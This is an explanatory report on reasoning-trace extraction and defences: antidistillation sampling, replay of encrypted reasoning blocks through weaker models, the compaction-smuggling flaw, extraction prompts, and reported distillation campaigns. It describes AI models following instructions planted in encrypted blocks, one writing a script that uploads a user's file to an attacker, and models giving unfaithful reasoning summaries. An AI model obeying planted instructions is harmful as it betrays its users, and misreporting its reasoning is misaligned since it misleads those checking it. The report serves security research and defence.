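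Libon and colleagues also argue that a test should let the copier ask more than once, because a defence that makes the teacher less accurate forces honest users to ask again when an answer is wrong. When they gave the copier as many queries as an honest user would need, the student recovered nearly all of its lost accuracy at the stronger settings.

In *The Distillation Game* (2026), Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues tested a copier who makes no extra queries and deletes nothing, but gives more weight in training to the traces that seem to help most. They also introduced a cheaper defence, Product-of-Experts, which samples from a blend of the teacher and a weaker proxy:

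p(token) ∝ p_teacher(token)^(1−γ) · p_proxy(token)^γ

This favours text that even the weaker model might have written, so a student can learn less from it. The table gives their results on GSM8K.

| Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Student, all traces weighted equally | Student, useful traces weighted more | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.0× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
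| Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

Under antidistillation sampling, honest users lose 5 points and the simple copier's student loses 23, but when the copier is more careful, both lose about 5. A provider would need to be very worried about copying to accept that, especially when generation takes nearly three times as long. Even the more careful copier only imitates the traces, and Javaheri and colleagues argue that adding reinforcement learning after imitation easily breaks such defences.

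### Newer methods with more natural traces

Several groups have tried to make the alterations less obvious. Allouah and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score traces on whether a reader could check each step, and Product-of-Experts produced more high-scoring traces than antidistillation sampling. They also report that trace rewriting can significantly reduce quality.

Dao and colleagues train a small add-on for the teacher's output, so no proxy model has to run while the teacher answers. Generation took about 22% longer than with no defence. When the teacher scored roughly 79% on GSM8K, the student scored 47.7%, compared with 50.8% under antidistillation sampling. GPT-4o mini also rated the traces as more fluent.

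Fluent traces can still contain bad reasoning. In a blinded check, 14 of 50 traces from the new method were not strictly valid, compared with 19 of 50 from antidistillation sampling, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Customers who use traces to verify answers may be worse off with these traces than with honest summaries.

Filtering the traces can also weaken the new method. When the copier discarded the 20% of traces that looked least natural, the student's accuracy rose from 34% to 45% at the strongest setting but barely changed at the mildest.

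Hartman and colleagues delete whole sentences from the teacher's trace and leave the remaining wording unchanged. They look for sentences that strongly influence the rest of the reasoning, starting with those that express doubt, make a plan or check earlier work. Students trained on the shortened traces did worse as deletions increased. Because the method never changes the answer, the teacher's accuracy stays the same and no longer measures how useful the trace is.

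A language model scored the traces for fluency, coherence and completeness, with 5 as the best score. On GSM8K, the original traces scored 4.9, and the score fell to 4.7 with up to 5 deletions, 3.1 with up to 10, and 1.1 with up to 30. In a standard statistical test of how predictable a text is, the deletions also departed further from normal than antidistillation sampling did. The deletions preserve more of the original content at mild settings, but they aren't generally harder to detect.

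Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, alter traces only for users the provider suspects of copying. They use activation steering, which Batra and colleagues tried against privacy leaks, to push the model's reasoning into an unhelpful style, such as dense jargon or a digression. They vary the style between requests. On GSM8K, three student models lost 9 to 11 points or slightly more, and a stronger one, Qwen3 8B, lost 6 to 7.

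Only the copier gets altered traces, so the protection depends on identifying the copier. When half or more of the responses in the training data were unaltered, the student model did about as well as with no defence, and the effect became pronounced only when at least three quarters were altered. A capable rewriting model also undid the effect of the alterations. Once cleaned, traces in some of the most disruptive styles were easier to learn from than ordinary ones, apparently because they contained more detail. Ma and colleagues' rewritten traces still worked as a defence after paraphrasing, but the paraphrasing model was much weaker than this rewriting model.

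The method in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) preserves output quality by leaving each user's output statistically unchanged. It links the random draws behind similar questions from different accounts, so a copier who spreads questions over many accounts collects overlapping material and learns less from each additional response. The method does not stop someone who needs only one trace, because they still get it in full.

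### Private data, dangerous detail and jailbreaks

An altered trace still has to make sense to a reader, so it tends to keep any private or dangerous information that was in the original. These researchers measured accuracy and readability but not leaks, so the effect on the other two harms has to be inferred from how the methods work.

The hospital model wrote another patient's social security number in its trace and then noted that it must refuse. Hartman and colleagues' method deletes plans and self-checks before facts, so it would probably remove the sentence about refusing and keep the number. Antidistillation sampling wouldn't reliably garble the number either, because a model copying a number from its instructions gives each correct digit a probability close to 100%. If that probability were 99.3% for every digit, as in the earlier example, all nine digits would be correct about 94%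 of the time.

Defences that act only on users suspected of copying the model would miss this leak, because a patient who asks one question about a neighbour doesn't look like a company collecting training data.

Rewriting could do more, since the second model reads the whole trace and could remove private data. Ma and colleagues instead require their rewriter to preserve the trace's meaning. A provider that told the rewriter to remove private data would be relying on a filter, and the filters in the earlier audits missed a good deal in long traces.

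It is unclear whether altering the trace would make jailbreaks harder. Deleting plans and self-checks may remove some of the safety reasoning that explains a refusal, but the H-CoT attack on o1 imitated ordinary task work, which would remain. Changing the trace's style might help more, because an attacker who copied the new style would match the model's real reasoning less closely, unless the defence had changed that reasoning in the same way. The attacker could still use examples of reasoning from open-weight models.

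## Security research on whether hidden traces stay hidden

Hiding a trace protects it only if nobody outside the company can recover it. In July 2026, researchers with ordinary customer accounts recovered hidden reasoning from models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The companies fixed the flaw, but within weeks another team found a gap in OpenAI's fix.

Both teams got the text from a model that could read it, without breaking any encryption. Better encryption alone can't fix that weakness.

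### Why providers give customers the encrypted text

A provider can send hidden traces to customers as encrypted reasoning blocks instead of storing them. This avoids storage costs and accommodates customers who choose a mode in which the provider retains none of their data. *The silent data leak hidden inside encrypted reasoning traces* (2026) compares the design to an encrypted web cookie, which a website can have the browser store and return on the next visit so that the site doesn't have to keep its own record.

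The seal has to stop customers from altering the trace as well as reading it. A model treats a returned block as its own earlier reasoning, and the experiments with forged reasoning showed how readily models act on text that resembles their own. Providers appear to use authenticated encryption, which turns the trace into scrambled text plus a tag:

(scrambled text, tag) = Encrypt(secret key, one-time number, trace, context)

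The tag is a checksum that nobody can compute without the key. If a customer changes one character of the block, the tag no longer matches and the provider rejects it. The context is extra information that the tag also covers, such as the name of the model. None of the three companies had published the details of its scheme by July 2026, so this description is based on what outsiders inferred from the blocks and error messages.

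A valid tag proves that the provider made the block. Unless the provider also ties the block to a specific customer and conversation, the tag doesn't prove that the block belongs to the customer who sends it or to the conversation it arrives in.

### Blocks that worked for any customer

In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green tested whether providers' encrypted reasoning blocks could be altered or reused. Any change to a block produced an error, but Anthropic and OpenAI both accepted unaltered blocks in the wrong order, in a new conversation, and from a different account. The most likely explanation is that each company used a single key for all its customers.

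In one of these tests, a model on one account reasoned about a social security number. When Matthew Green sent the encrypted block of that reasoning from a second account, GPT-5.5 wrote the same number without being asked for it. This worked only occasionally, because a model that had reasoned about keeping a secret usually still withheld it after the replay. OpenAI replied that it couldn't reproduce the finding. Anthropic said it saw no security implications but might warn developers to be more careful.

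Two months later, Panfilov and colleagues made the recovery reliable by using a different model to read the block. Companies let blocks move between models so that a customer can switch to a cheaper one mid-conversation without losing the earlier reasoning. In the researchers' July tests, any Gemini model could read any other's blocks. The same was true of Claude models, except that only Fable 5 could read Fable 5's. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could read each other's blocks and those of all earlier generations, but the older models couldn't read GPT-5.6 blocks.

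Companies train their strongest models hardest to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning, and smaller models often lack that training. A trace by Claude Opus 4.8 was therefore only as safe as the least protected model that could read it. That model was Claude Haiku 4.5, which revealed the traces in response to one fixed request. OpenAI's traces were much harder to extract because the weakest model that could read them, GPT-5.6 Luna, had its own safeguards.

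The researchers estimate that recovering 10,000 traces through Haiku would have cost about $720. They also point out that monitoring the strong model might not reveal the theft, because someone who collected blocks from other people's published logs would never have to query that model.

### Was the recovered text genuine?

A model that claims to be copying hidden text may be paraphrasing it or making it up. To check, Panfilov and colleagues gave the source models 120 programming problems from Codeforces, a competition site. They compared the length of the recovered text with the token count that providers report for billing:

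ratio = tokens in the recovered text / tokens the provider reported

The two counts were close for most problems in every model tested. A close match rules out short summaries and long inventions, but an invented trace of the right length would also match. Only the providers have the originals, so the researchers couldn't check the text word by word. The model that reads the block generates its copy by sampling, so it may get some words wrong even when the length is right.

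The secrets the researchers later found in published logs are stronger evidence that a model read the encrypted blocks. A model can't guess a long random password, so if it produces one from an encrypted block, and the same password appears elsewhere in the log, it must have read the block. This assumes the model received the block without the conversation, as in the researchers' basic method. About nine in ten of the private items recovered from real users' logs also appeared in the visible conversation. These matches support the recovered passages that contain the secrets, but they are little evidence that the wording around them is accurate.

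Some of the recovered GPT-5 reasoning also consisted of clipped, barely grammatical notes, similar to text that earlier research had reported from OpenAI's models.

If the recovered text is accurate, some reasoning summaries are misleading. On one competition problem, the summary for Opus 4.8 described a methodical geometric solution, but in the recovered trace the model began by recognising a known problem and stating the correct answer, before trying to solve it. Panfilov and colleagues say they found a considerable number of unfaithful summaries, though they didn't measure how common these were. A customer who used such a summary to check how the model reached its answer would be misled.

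### Secrets in published logs

Developers often publish logs of their sessions with AI agents so that others can reproduce or study the work, and these logs usually include the encrypted blocks. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites for sharing code and data. They recovered the text of 315,320 blocks and used a language model to flag private information in it.

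Only 1,028 blocks, or 0.3%, contained sensitive items. But sessions averaged 47 blocks each, so a higher share of sessions, 4.9% (328), leaked at least one item. The leaks were clustered, with an average of about three leaking blocks per affected session.

Some of the sessions were benchmark runs, in which the personal details can belong to invented people. In the sessions of real users, the researchers counted 704 distinct private items. They included:

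- 62 keys for programming interfaces
- 33 passwords
- 24 access tokens
- 7 private encryption keys
- 30 personal email addresses

The visible conversation already contained 640 of the 704 items, so an attacker could have read those without using the encrypted blocks. The other 64, about 9%, leaked only through the traces. Some may have come from a memory feature that gave the model information from earlier sessions. Others probably remained in the trace after the developer had deleted them from the visible text.

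Asking an agent to remove secrets from a project before publication can cause this kind of leak, because the agent rereads the history and lists in its trace the values it has to remove. In one log, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex repeated the keys it was supposed to remove before the project went onto GitHub. The published files can be clean while the encrypted block still contains those values.

The developer can't read the block to notice the problem, or edit it without breaking the tag. Panfilov and colleagues recommend deleting every block before publishing, which is the only safe course. For this leak, a hidden trace is more dangerous to the user than a visible one (H > V in the notation of the first section), because the developer could search and correct a visible trace.

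The survey was a limited search that relied on a language model to decide what counted as private. The researchers suspect that logs on private machines hold more secrets than published ones, which seems likely since people publish selectively. They don't report evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaw to read the logs.

### Harmful detail and planted instructions

Panfilov and colleagues also showed that a commercial model can produce a harmful trace but give a harmless answer, as the audits had found with open-weight models. They worded a request about car theft so that the detail would appear in the reasoning. Opus 4.8 answered with advice for manufacturers, but the recovered trace covered how thieves exploit particular weaknesses. This is a single example, and some of those weaknesses were already notorious, so it shows that harmful detail can be obtained this way but not that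 a criminal would gain much from it.

Besides leaking secrets, portable encrypted blocks could carry malicious instructions into a model. An attacker could publish a log with an instruction hidden in one of these blocks, where neither a person nor a filter that reads only the visible text would see it. If someone resumed the session, their model would receive the instruction as if it were its own earlier reasoning. In a test, GPT-5.6 Sol received such a block and then an ordinary request for a script to edit a presentation. The script it wrote also uploaded the file to the attacker's server. Claude Opus 4.7 followed a similar hidden instruction during a long research task.

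### Repairing the blocks

The researchers told the companies about these attacks before publishing, and by August 2026 the attacks no longer worked. The researchers also propose several fixes, which protect against different attackers.

| Repair | Reading other people's blocks | Recovering one's own hidden traces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bind the block to a user | Prevents it | No effect | Very little |
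| Bind it to a conversation | Prevents it | Makes it harder | Complicates editing and branching |
| Reject blocks from other models | Makes it harder | Blocks the route through a weaker model | Loses reasoning when the customer changes model |
| Store traces on the server | Prevents it | Removes the block, but the model can still read the trace | Storage, and conflict with zero retention |
| Retire the old keys | Prevents it for logs already published | Prevents it for old blocks | Breaks saved sessions |

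A provider can easily bind a block to its user by adding an account number to the context and comparing it with the sender's. This would protect developers who publish logs, but it would not stop a company from copying the model, because the company generates the traces from its own accounts.

To bind a block to its conversation as well, Panfilov and colleagues propose a chain of hashes. A hash H turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. The context of each new block would contain

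τ_(n+1) = H(user ‖ session ‖ H(τ_n ‖ salt_2) ‖ salt_1)

where τ_n stands for the previous block's reasoning, ‖ joins two pieces of text, and the salts are extra values mixed into the hash. If someone moves a block to another account or conversation, or puts it after a different block, the fingerprint no longer matches and the provider can reject it.

Honest customers sometimes need to break the chain, though, since they may go back and try a different question or shorten a long history to save money. The researchers would therefore require the surviving blocks to stay in order but allow some to be missing. An attacker could still replay a whole conversation in its original order to a model that will transcribe it. That takes far more effort than sending one captured block, so the chain mainly prevents low-effort extraction at scale.

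If the provider stores the reasoning on its servers, the customer holds only a random identifier instead of the block. The provider would still have to check who uses the identifier and with which model, or the identifier would be as portable as the block. A simpler option, which some models already support, is to delete the reasoning after each turn, but then the model can't use it in the next one.

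The new bindings don't protect logs that are already public. The blocks in those logs don't identify their owner, so the provider has to retire the key that opens them. Customers with paused work would then need a transition period to prove that a session was theirs and have its blocks reissued.

The companies have since announced changes along these lines. OpenAI now ties protected reasoning to the messages before it, and O'Shei reports that its system drops the reasoning if anyone edits an earlier message. Anthropic announced its measures in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). According to 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report on that announcement, older Claude models can no longer read the reasoning of newer ones, and only the organisation that made a Sonnet 5.5 request can use the reasoning it produced. Programming accounts created after 31 August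 2026 can't edit the conversation history with Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5.

### A gap in OpenAI's first repair

OpenAI's August repair stopped customers from passing a reasoning block to a different model. It didn't cover compaction, a feature that shortens a long conversation by having a model condense it into a new encrypted item. Researchers at the security company Xint discovered this gap the same month (Becker, 2026, *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling*).

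Compaction ran on the model that had written the reasoning, so the new check didn't apply. The condensed item could contain that reasoning, and OpenAI hadn't secured it, so other models could still open it. Xint used GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, two much older models, to recover reasoning written by GPT-5.6 Sol, and succeeded at every level of reasoning effort it tried.

OpenAI deployed a fix on 23 October and paid Xint $6,000, but it hasn't publicly described what it changed. Becker says the flaw allowed large-scale distillation. That is plausible because the method needs so few steps, but Xint didn't report training a model on the text (Mascellino, 2026, *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*).

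The flaw shows why protecting only the original block is not enough. Anything a model writes after reading a trace, including a summary for its own later use, could contain a copy of it.

### When the model repeats its own reasoning

Even if only one model can decrypt an encrypted block, that model can still reveal the text, so Panfilov and colleagues call encrypted reasoning "semi-hidden" at best. The operators of a campaign that OpenAI traced back to early July 2026 also manipulated the models rather than attacking the encryption.

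When a model writes out reasoning on request, researchers cannot easily tell whether it is copying its hidden trace or composing a new explanation. Lu, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret*, addressed this by attacking open-weight models, whose traces they could record. Their attack shows the target model worked examples, written by another model, that include the reasoning in the visible reply. The target then tends to do the same for a new question. The researchers suspect the attack works because developers train models to keep reasoning private mainly in ordinary conversation, while the examples resemble computer output.

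For each question they compared three texts. The ordinary trace, r_0, is what the model writes to itself when nobody attacks it. The trace under attack, r_1, is what it writes to itself while answering the attacker. The exposed trace, r_2, is the reasoning that appears in the reply. They then applied four tests:

1. **Structure:** can a program separate the reply into reasoning and an answer?
2. **Fidelity:** does r_2 resemble r_1, the reasoning that the model has just done in private?
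3. **Preservation:** do r_1 and the final answer resemble what the model produces without the attack?
4. **Usefulness:** does a student model learn from r_2?

They measured resemblance by ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. In its usual form the score is

overlap = 2 × (shared words) / (words in the first text + words in the second)

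If the hidden trace reads "remainder 147 then remainder 21" and the reply reads "remainder 147 so 21", the texts share three words in the same order and contain nine in total, so the score is 2 × 3/9, or 0.67. Two ordinary traces for the same question would not score 1, because the model samples its words anew each time.

The table gives results on 500 questions from a set of reasoning problems. For comparison, the first row shows the results of a plain request to repeat the reasoning.

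| Target model | Correct structure | Exposed and hidden, r_2 and r_1 | Attacked and ordinary, r_1 and r_0 | Exposed and ordinary, r_2 and r_0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, plain request | 96% | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3 14B | 78% | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 32B | 61% | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 77% | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3 235B | 90% | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 89% | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
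| Gemma 4 31B | 82% | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

The plain request nearly always produced responses in the right format, but their reasoning had little in common with the hidden trace. A study that checked only for plausible reasoning would have counted these responses as successful extractions. Under the attack, four of the six models revealed text that overlapped heavily with their hidden traces.

Lu and colleagues describe Qwen3.6 27B as essentially immune because they judge the models mainly by the last column, but the fidelity column suggests otherwise. That model copied its hidden reasoning about as closely as Qwen3 14B did, though the attack had changed the reasoning more. Someone who wants to copy worked solutions would have little reason to care whether the model would have reasoned the same way on another occasion. The largest Qwen model, with 235 billion parameters, resisted well by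 both measures.

The attack also affected answers somewhat. Qwen3 14B's answer match rate was 34%, compared with 39% after the plain request. Gemma 4 31B, which had the highest overlap with its ordinary reasoning, had a match rate of only 16%.

To test usefulness, the researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on 10,000 questions' worth of output from Qwen3 14B, then tested it on four sets of mathematics problems and one of programming problems. Averaging its scores over the five tests gives:

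| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 26.0 |
| Answers only | 15.2 |
| Summaries of the trace | 26.0 |
| Traces rebuilt by Trace Inversion | 25.9 |
| Exposed traces | 29.9 |
| Exposed traces with correct answers | 31.5 |
| Real hidden traces | 32.2 |

Lu and colleagues report that training a student on exposed traces gave about twice the performance of training it on answers alone. As in the Trace Inversion experiments, much of that difference arose because answer-only training made the student worse. Compared with the untrained student, the best exposed traces added 5.5 points and the real traces added 6.2.

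The average gap is small, but it varies by test. On JEEBench's mathematics questions, the student scored 48.5% with real traces and only 35.2% with exposed ones, while exposed traces did better on MATH500 and programming. The researchers also chose the best version of each student by its scores on these same tests, so all the results look somewhat better than someone copying a model should expect.

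Prompt-level defences did little to stop the leaks. A training-based defence cut the overlap between exposed and hidden reasoning from 0.48 to 0.15 for Qwen3 14B, in a version of the test where the undefended score was lower. But it also cut the answer match rate from 34% to 13%, so it seems to have made the model worse at the task.

The experiment doesn't show how often the attack would work on a commercial system. Lu and colleagues deliberately didn't try it on one, and providers add further safeguards, such as filters that compare the reply with the hidden trace. The experiment is mainly useful as a standard for judging extraction claims. Only the provider could apply the second and third tests to a closed model, which is why Panfilov and colleagues had to rely on token counts.

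### Information that leaks without any text

Some information can leak even if no model repeats any of its reasoning. In the project where he replayed encrypted blocks, Matthew Green also gave a model a secret and asked it to do a task that needed much more reasoning if a given bit of the secret was 1 than if it was 0. The visible answer was the same either way, but the length of the encrypted block, the number of reasoning tokens and the response time all differed. He ran ten trials for each bit of an eight-bit secret.

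This is a slow way to steal a secret, and it works only if the model will perform a task that depends on that secret. Stronger encryption wouldn't prevent it, because the signal is the amount of computation. Latent reasoning wouldn't necessarily prevent it either. A model that always runs the same number of latent passes would give no such signal during latent reasoning, but one that loops for longer on harder problems could still reveal the secret through its response time.

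## Extraction campaigns seen by AI companies, and the defences they report

Panfilov and colleagues recovered hidden traces to show that it could be done. That same summer, others were trying to do it in bulk. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described large campaigns to extract their models' reasoning, and both have since reported that extraction works much less well.

The campaigns leave little doubt that rivals want the traces, but it is far less clear how much reasoning the rivals obtained or how much it improved their models.

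### February 2026: most requests sought answers

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all reported distillation by outsiders in February 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes three campaigns to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Together, the campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and its reply.

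| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Attempts to get reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning on varied tasks, grading, rewording of politically sensitive questions | Asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Tried to extract and reconstruct traces in a later phase |
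| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | None reported |

MiniMax produced nearly four fifths of the exchanges. The other two campaigns made up about 3.6 million, and only some of those requests were attempts to extract reasoning.

DeepSeek's operators asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed response and write it out step by step. This amounts to trace inversion with Claude itself as the inversion model, so it didn't use Claude's hidden trace and would work even if there were none. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against set criteria. In reinforcement learning, these grades can replace the program that checks each attempt, and the student model then learns from Claude's judgement without seeing any of its reasoning.

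Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that run large networks of fake accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, which is the best sign that this was copying and not ordinary use.

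Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in the attributions, which it based on IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, what other companies had seen. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attributions.

OpenAI made its disclosure in a letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had "developed code to access U.S. AI models". Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* covers distillation alongside hostile groups' other uses of AI. Toner (2026) cited all three companies' accounts in testimony to the US Senate that April.

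### The largest campaign went after reasoning

*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reported that in late June Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models. Anthropic published the details on 10 September in its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

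Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*, puts the total at nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns, about twelve times the earlier scale. Alibaba was responsible for 151 million, between May and July. In February the biggest campaign had targeted code and tool use, but the Alibaba campaign targeted the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). The operators had to use tricks to get the full reasoning text, and in one case they presented their request as a translation job.

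Some of the 151 million exchanges aimed at reasoning may have produced only refusals, so the number of stolen traces may be lower.

The labs also gathered data in ways that don't look like a customer asking questions. Some fed their own users' conversations into Claude, or silently passed their own customers' requests to it. Others bought transcripts of people's Claude sessions from resellers. Rerouted requests make the totals harder to interpret, because they serve paying customers as well as producing training data. Buying transcripts weakens account bans as a defence, since the buyer doesn't need an account. Anthropic's count of exchanges also doesn't measure the loss of privacy for people who thought they were talking to one company's model but had their words sent to another's.

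### OpenAI's July campaign

On 30 September, OpenAI disclosed a much smaller campaign aimed entirely at hidden reasoning. The operators moved encrypted reasoning blocks between conversations, using the weakness that Panfilov and colleagues were testing that month.

The Japanese news article *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that the activity began on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, when more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests. That averages fewer than four requests per user over the two days, compared with nearly 700 exchanges per account in the February campaigns against Claude. Four requests would be unlikely to trigger a limit on individual accounts, so OpenAI could only have recognised this as a campaign by looking across accounts.

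The 16,000 requests were attempts. OpenAI's count doesn't show how many succeeded, and so it doesn't show how much reasoning the operators took away.

OpenAI attributed the core of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, which leaves open who the other users were. It was also careful about purpose, calling the activity "consistent with adversarial distillation". The news article *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) went further, reporting an accusation that Moonshot had used distillation on a wide scale to improve its own models. Someone who extracts thousands of traces very likely intends to train on them, but evidence of extraction doesn't show that the training took place.

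### How the companies block extraction

Both companies now check individual requests and also look for groups of accounts that act together.

OpenAI's first defence is to train the model on attacks that worked in the past, so that it recognises and refuses requests for its reasoning while still giving ordinary explanations. One classifier then screens inputs, and another screens outputs. The output classifier also checks the values that the model passes to outside tools, because a model could give a harmless answer but put its reasoning into a tool request. The repairs to the encrypted blocks are a further defence behind these checks. OpenAI also investigates clusters of related accounts, and acts against several thousand to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

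Anthropic's system is similar. A two-stage classifier catches extraction attempts, such as requests for Claude to translate its earlier reasoning or write it inside particular tags. Anthropic tightens usage limits on accounts that make repeated attempts, and since 24 September it has charged for the requests it blocks. The company says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack.

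Some of these defences also hurt honest customers. When OpenAI's system drops reasoning because a developer's software has edited the conversation, the model has to redo that reasoning, which costs more, takes longer and can make the answer worse. O'Shei objects to the whole approach, arguing that users pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to notice when an automated process is going wrong. OpenAI also restricts more than text extraction. Its revised usage policy, in force since 20 November, forbids customers to use its models to grade or select data in order to build a competitor. That would rule out using them as DeepSeek used Claude, though OpenAI can enforce the rule only when it detects violations.

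### What the reported improvements measure

On 20 November, OpenAI published the results of an internal test in which six attacker models tried to extract a target model's reasoning, changing their approach as it replied. The attackers had only the information an outside user would have. The table shows their average success rate.

| What the attacker tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra, defences at launch | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated defences |
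|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

Extraction success fell by a factor of 270 for earlier reasoning and about 25 for current reasoning. This difference makes sense because a provider can refuse to load an old reasoning block that appears in the wrong place, but it can't withhold a model's current reasoning from the model itself. Only the model's refusals and the classifiers protect that text.

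These improvements are large even against someone with many accounts. A campaign the size of July's two-day peak, 16,000 requests, would recover about 8,640 earlier traces at the old rate and 32 at the new one, if each request succeeded as often as an attack in the test.

A real campaign would probably do somewhat better than the published rates. Those are averages over six attackers, and a real attacker would use the best method available. If five of the six had always failed and the sixth had succeeded 1.2% of the time, the average would be 0.2%. The attackers were also limited to methods they could find themselves, so a low rate in this test can't rule out a gap they missed. Xint found such a gap when its attack through compaction got around a repair that OpenAI had already made.

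OpenAI changed the model and the defences together, so the test doesn't show which helped more. Testing GPT-6 Astra with the new defences would separate the two effects, and OpenAI has already begun applying some of those defences to that model. A more serious omission is the false-positive rate, the share of honest requests that the defences block. A provider could reach 0.2% by refusing every question that mentions reasoning, so without the false-positive rate outsiders can't tell how much usefulness OpenAI gave up.

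Anthropic reports a false-positive rate of under 0.1% for its classifier. That is low, but a company that receives 100 million honest requests a day could still wrongly block up to 100,000 of them daily, and Anthropic now charges for requests it wrongly blocks.

Its main figure is a different kind of measurement. Anthropic wrote on 12 October that "early evidence" suggested a fall of around 90 to 99% in the data harvested by distillers. A Reuters report, Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), quotes the more exact version: "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" was 10 to 100 times lower than before. So this is an estimate of what happened in real traffic, where OpenAI reported the odds of success in a laboratory test. Real traffic is closer to what matters, but Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises.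 If E is the number of tokens extracted and d the share that Anthropic detects, then

measured ratio = (d_after · E_after) / (d_before · E_before)

Suppose the defences only halved extraction, but the remaining distillers hid so well that the detection rate fell from 80% to 8%. Detected extraction would fall to 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 of its earlier level, and the company would report a 95% reduction. Nothing suggests that detection fell this far, and Anthropic may have corrected for any fall, but distillers who face bans have a strong incentive to avoid detection.

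The estimate also leaves out two ways of copying Claude. According to 日本時事新聞, it covers only Anthropic's own platform, while the February campaigns had also used Claude through other companies' cloud services. It measures only extracted reasoning, so a distiller who switched from collecting traces to collecting answers would count as a success for the defence. A 99% fall in extracted reasoning might make very little difference to a campaign like MiniMax's, which targeted code and tool use.

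### The US government's case

The US government has adopted the companies' view of the problem. In a memorandum of 23 April 2026, the White House science office described "deliberate, industrial-scale" campaigns by foreign entities based mainly in China (quoted by the Washington think tank CNAS, 2026). On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development, as reported in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

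The agencies describe attempts to extract reasoning, and software that switches to another access route when a provider blocks one. They also found that the companies checked whether providers had altered a model's behaviour to hinder copying, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Such checks are a problem for antidistillation methods, which work best when the copier trains on the text without inspecting it.

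Some of the accusations concern answers rather than reasoning traces. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) summarises the advisory's accusations against each company. The agencies accuse Moonshot of using data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 and data from GPT-4o to train the earlier Kimi K2. GPT-4o doesn't write a reasoning trace, so any data Moonshot took from it must have been ordinary output. The agencies also accuse DeepSeek of running an organised campaign since late 2024 to produce training data for R1, and reject its claim that it needed very little computing power.

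The advisory is not fully independent confirmation. Caixin Global reports that OpenAI and Anthropic pushed hard for the investigation. Much of the evidence about traffic to their models could also only have come from them.

### The dispute over what rivals gained

Anthropic argued in February that Chinese labs' rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models", and concluded that the US should keep its limits on chip exports. OpenAI supports tighter chip controls, as well as sanctions on foreign groups that extract capabilities. Both companies would gain commercially if the government acted on these arguments, and neither published an estimate of how much of any rival's progress came from distillation.

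Sceptics have concentrated on this gap. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reported in July on researchers' response to American officials who accused Moonshot of stealing intellectual property for the model. The researchers said there was no evidence of distillation, and some pointed to Kimi K3's own technical innovations. The September disclosures have since weakened the claim that there was no evidence. They don't refute the argument about innovation, since a company can copy a rival's outputs and still owe most of its progress to its own work. Nor do they refute Lambert's view that open-weight models can now serve as teacher models.

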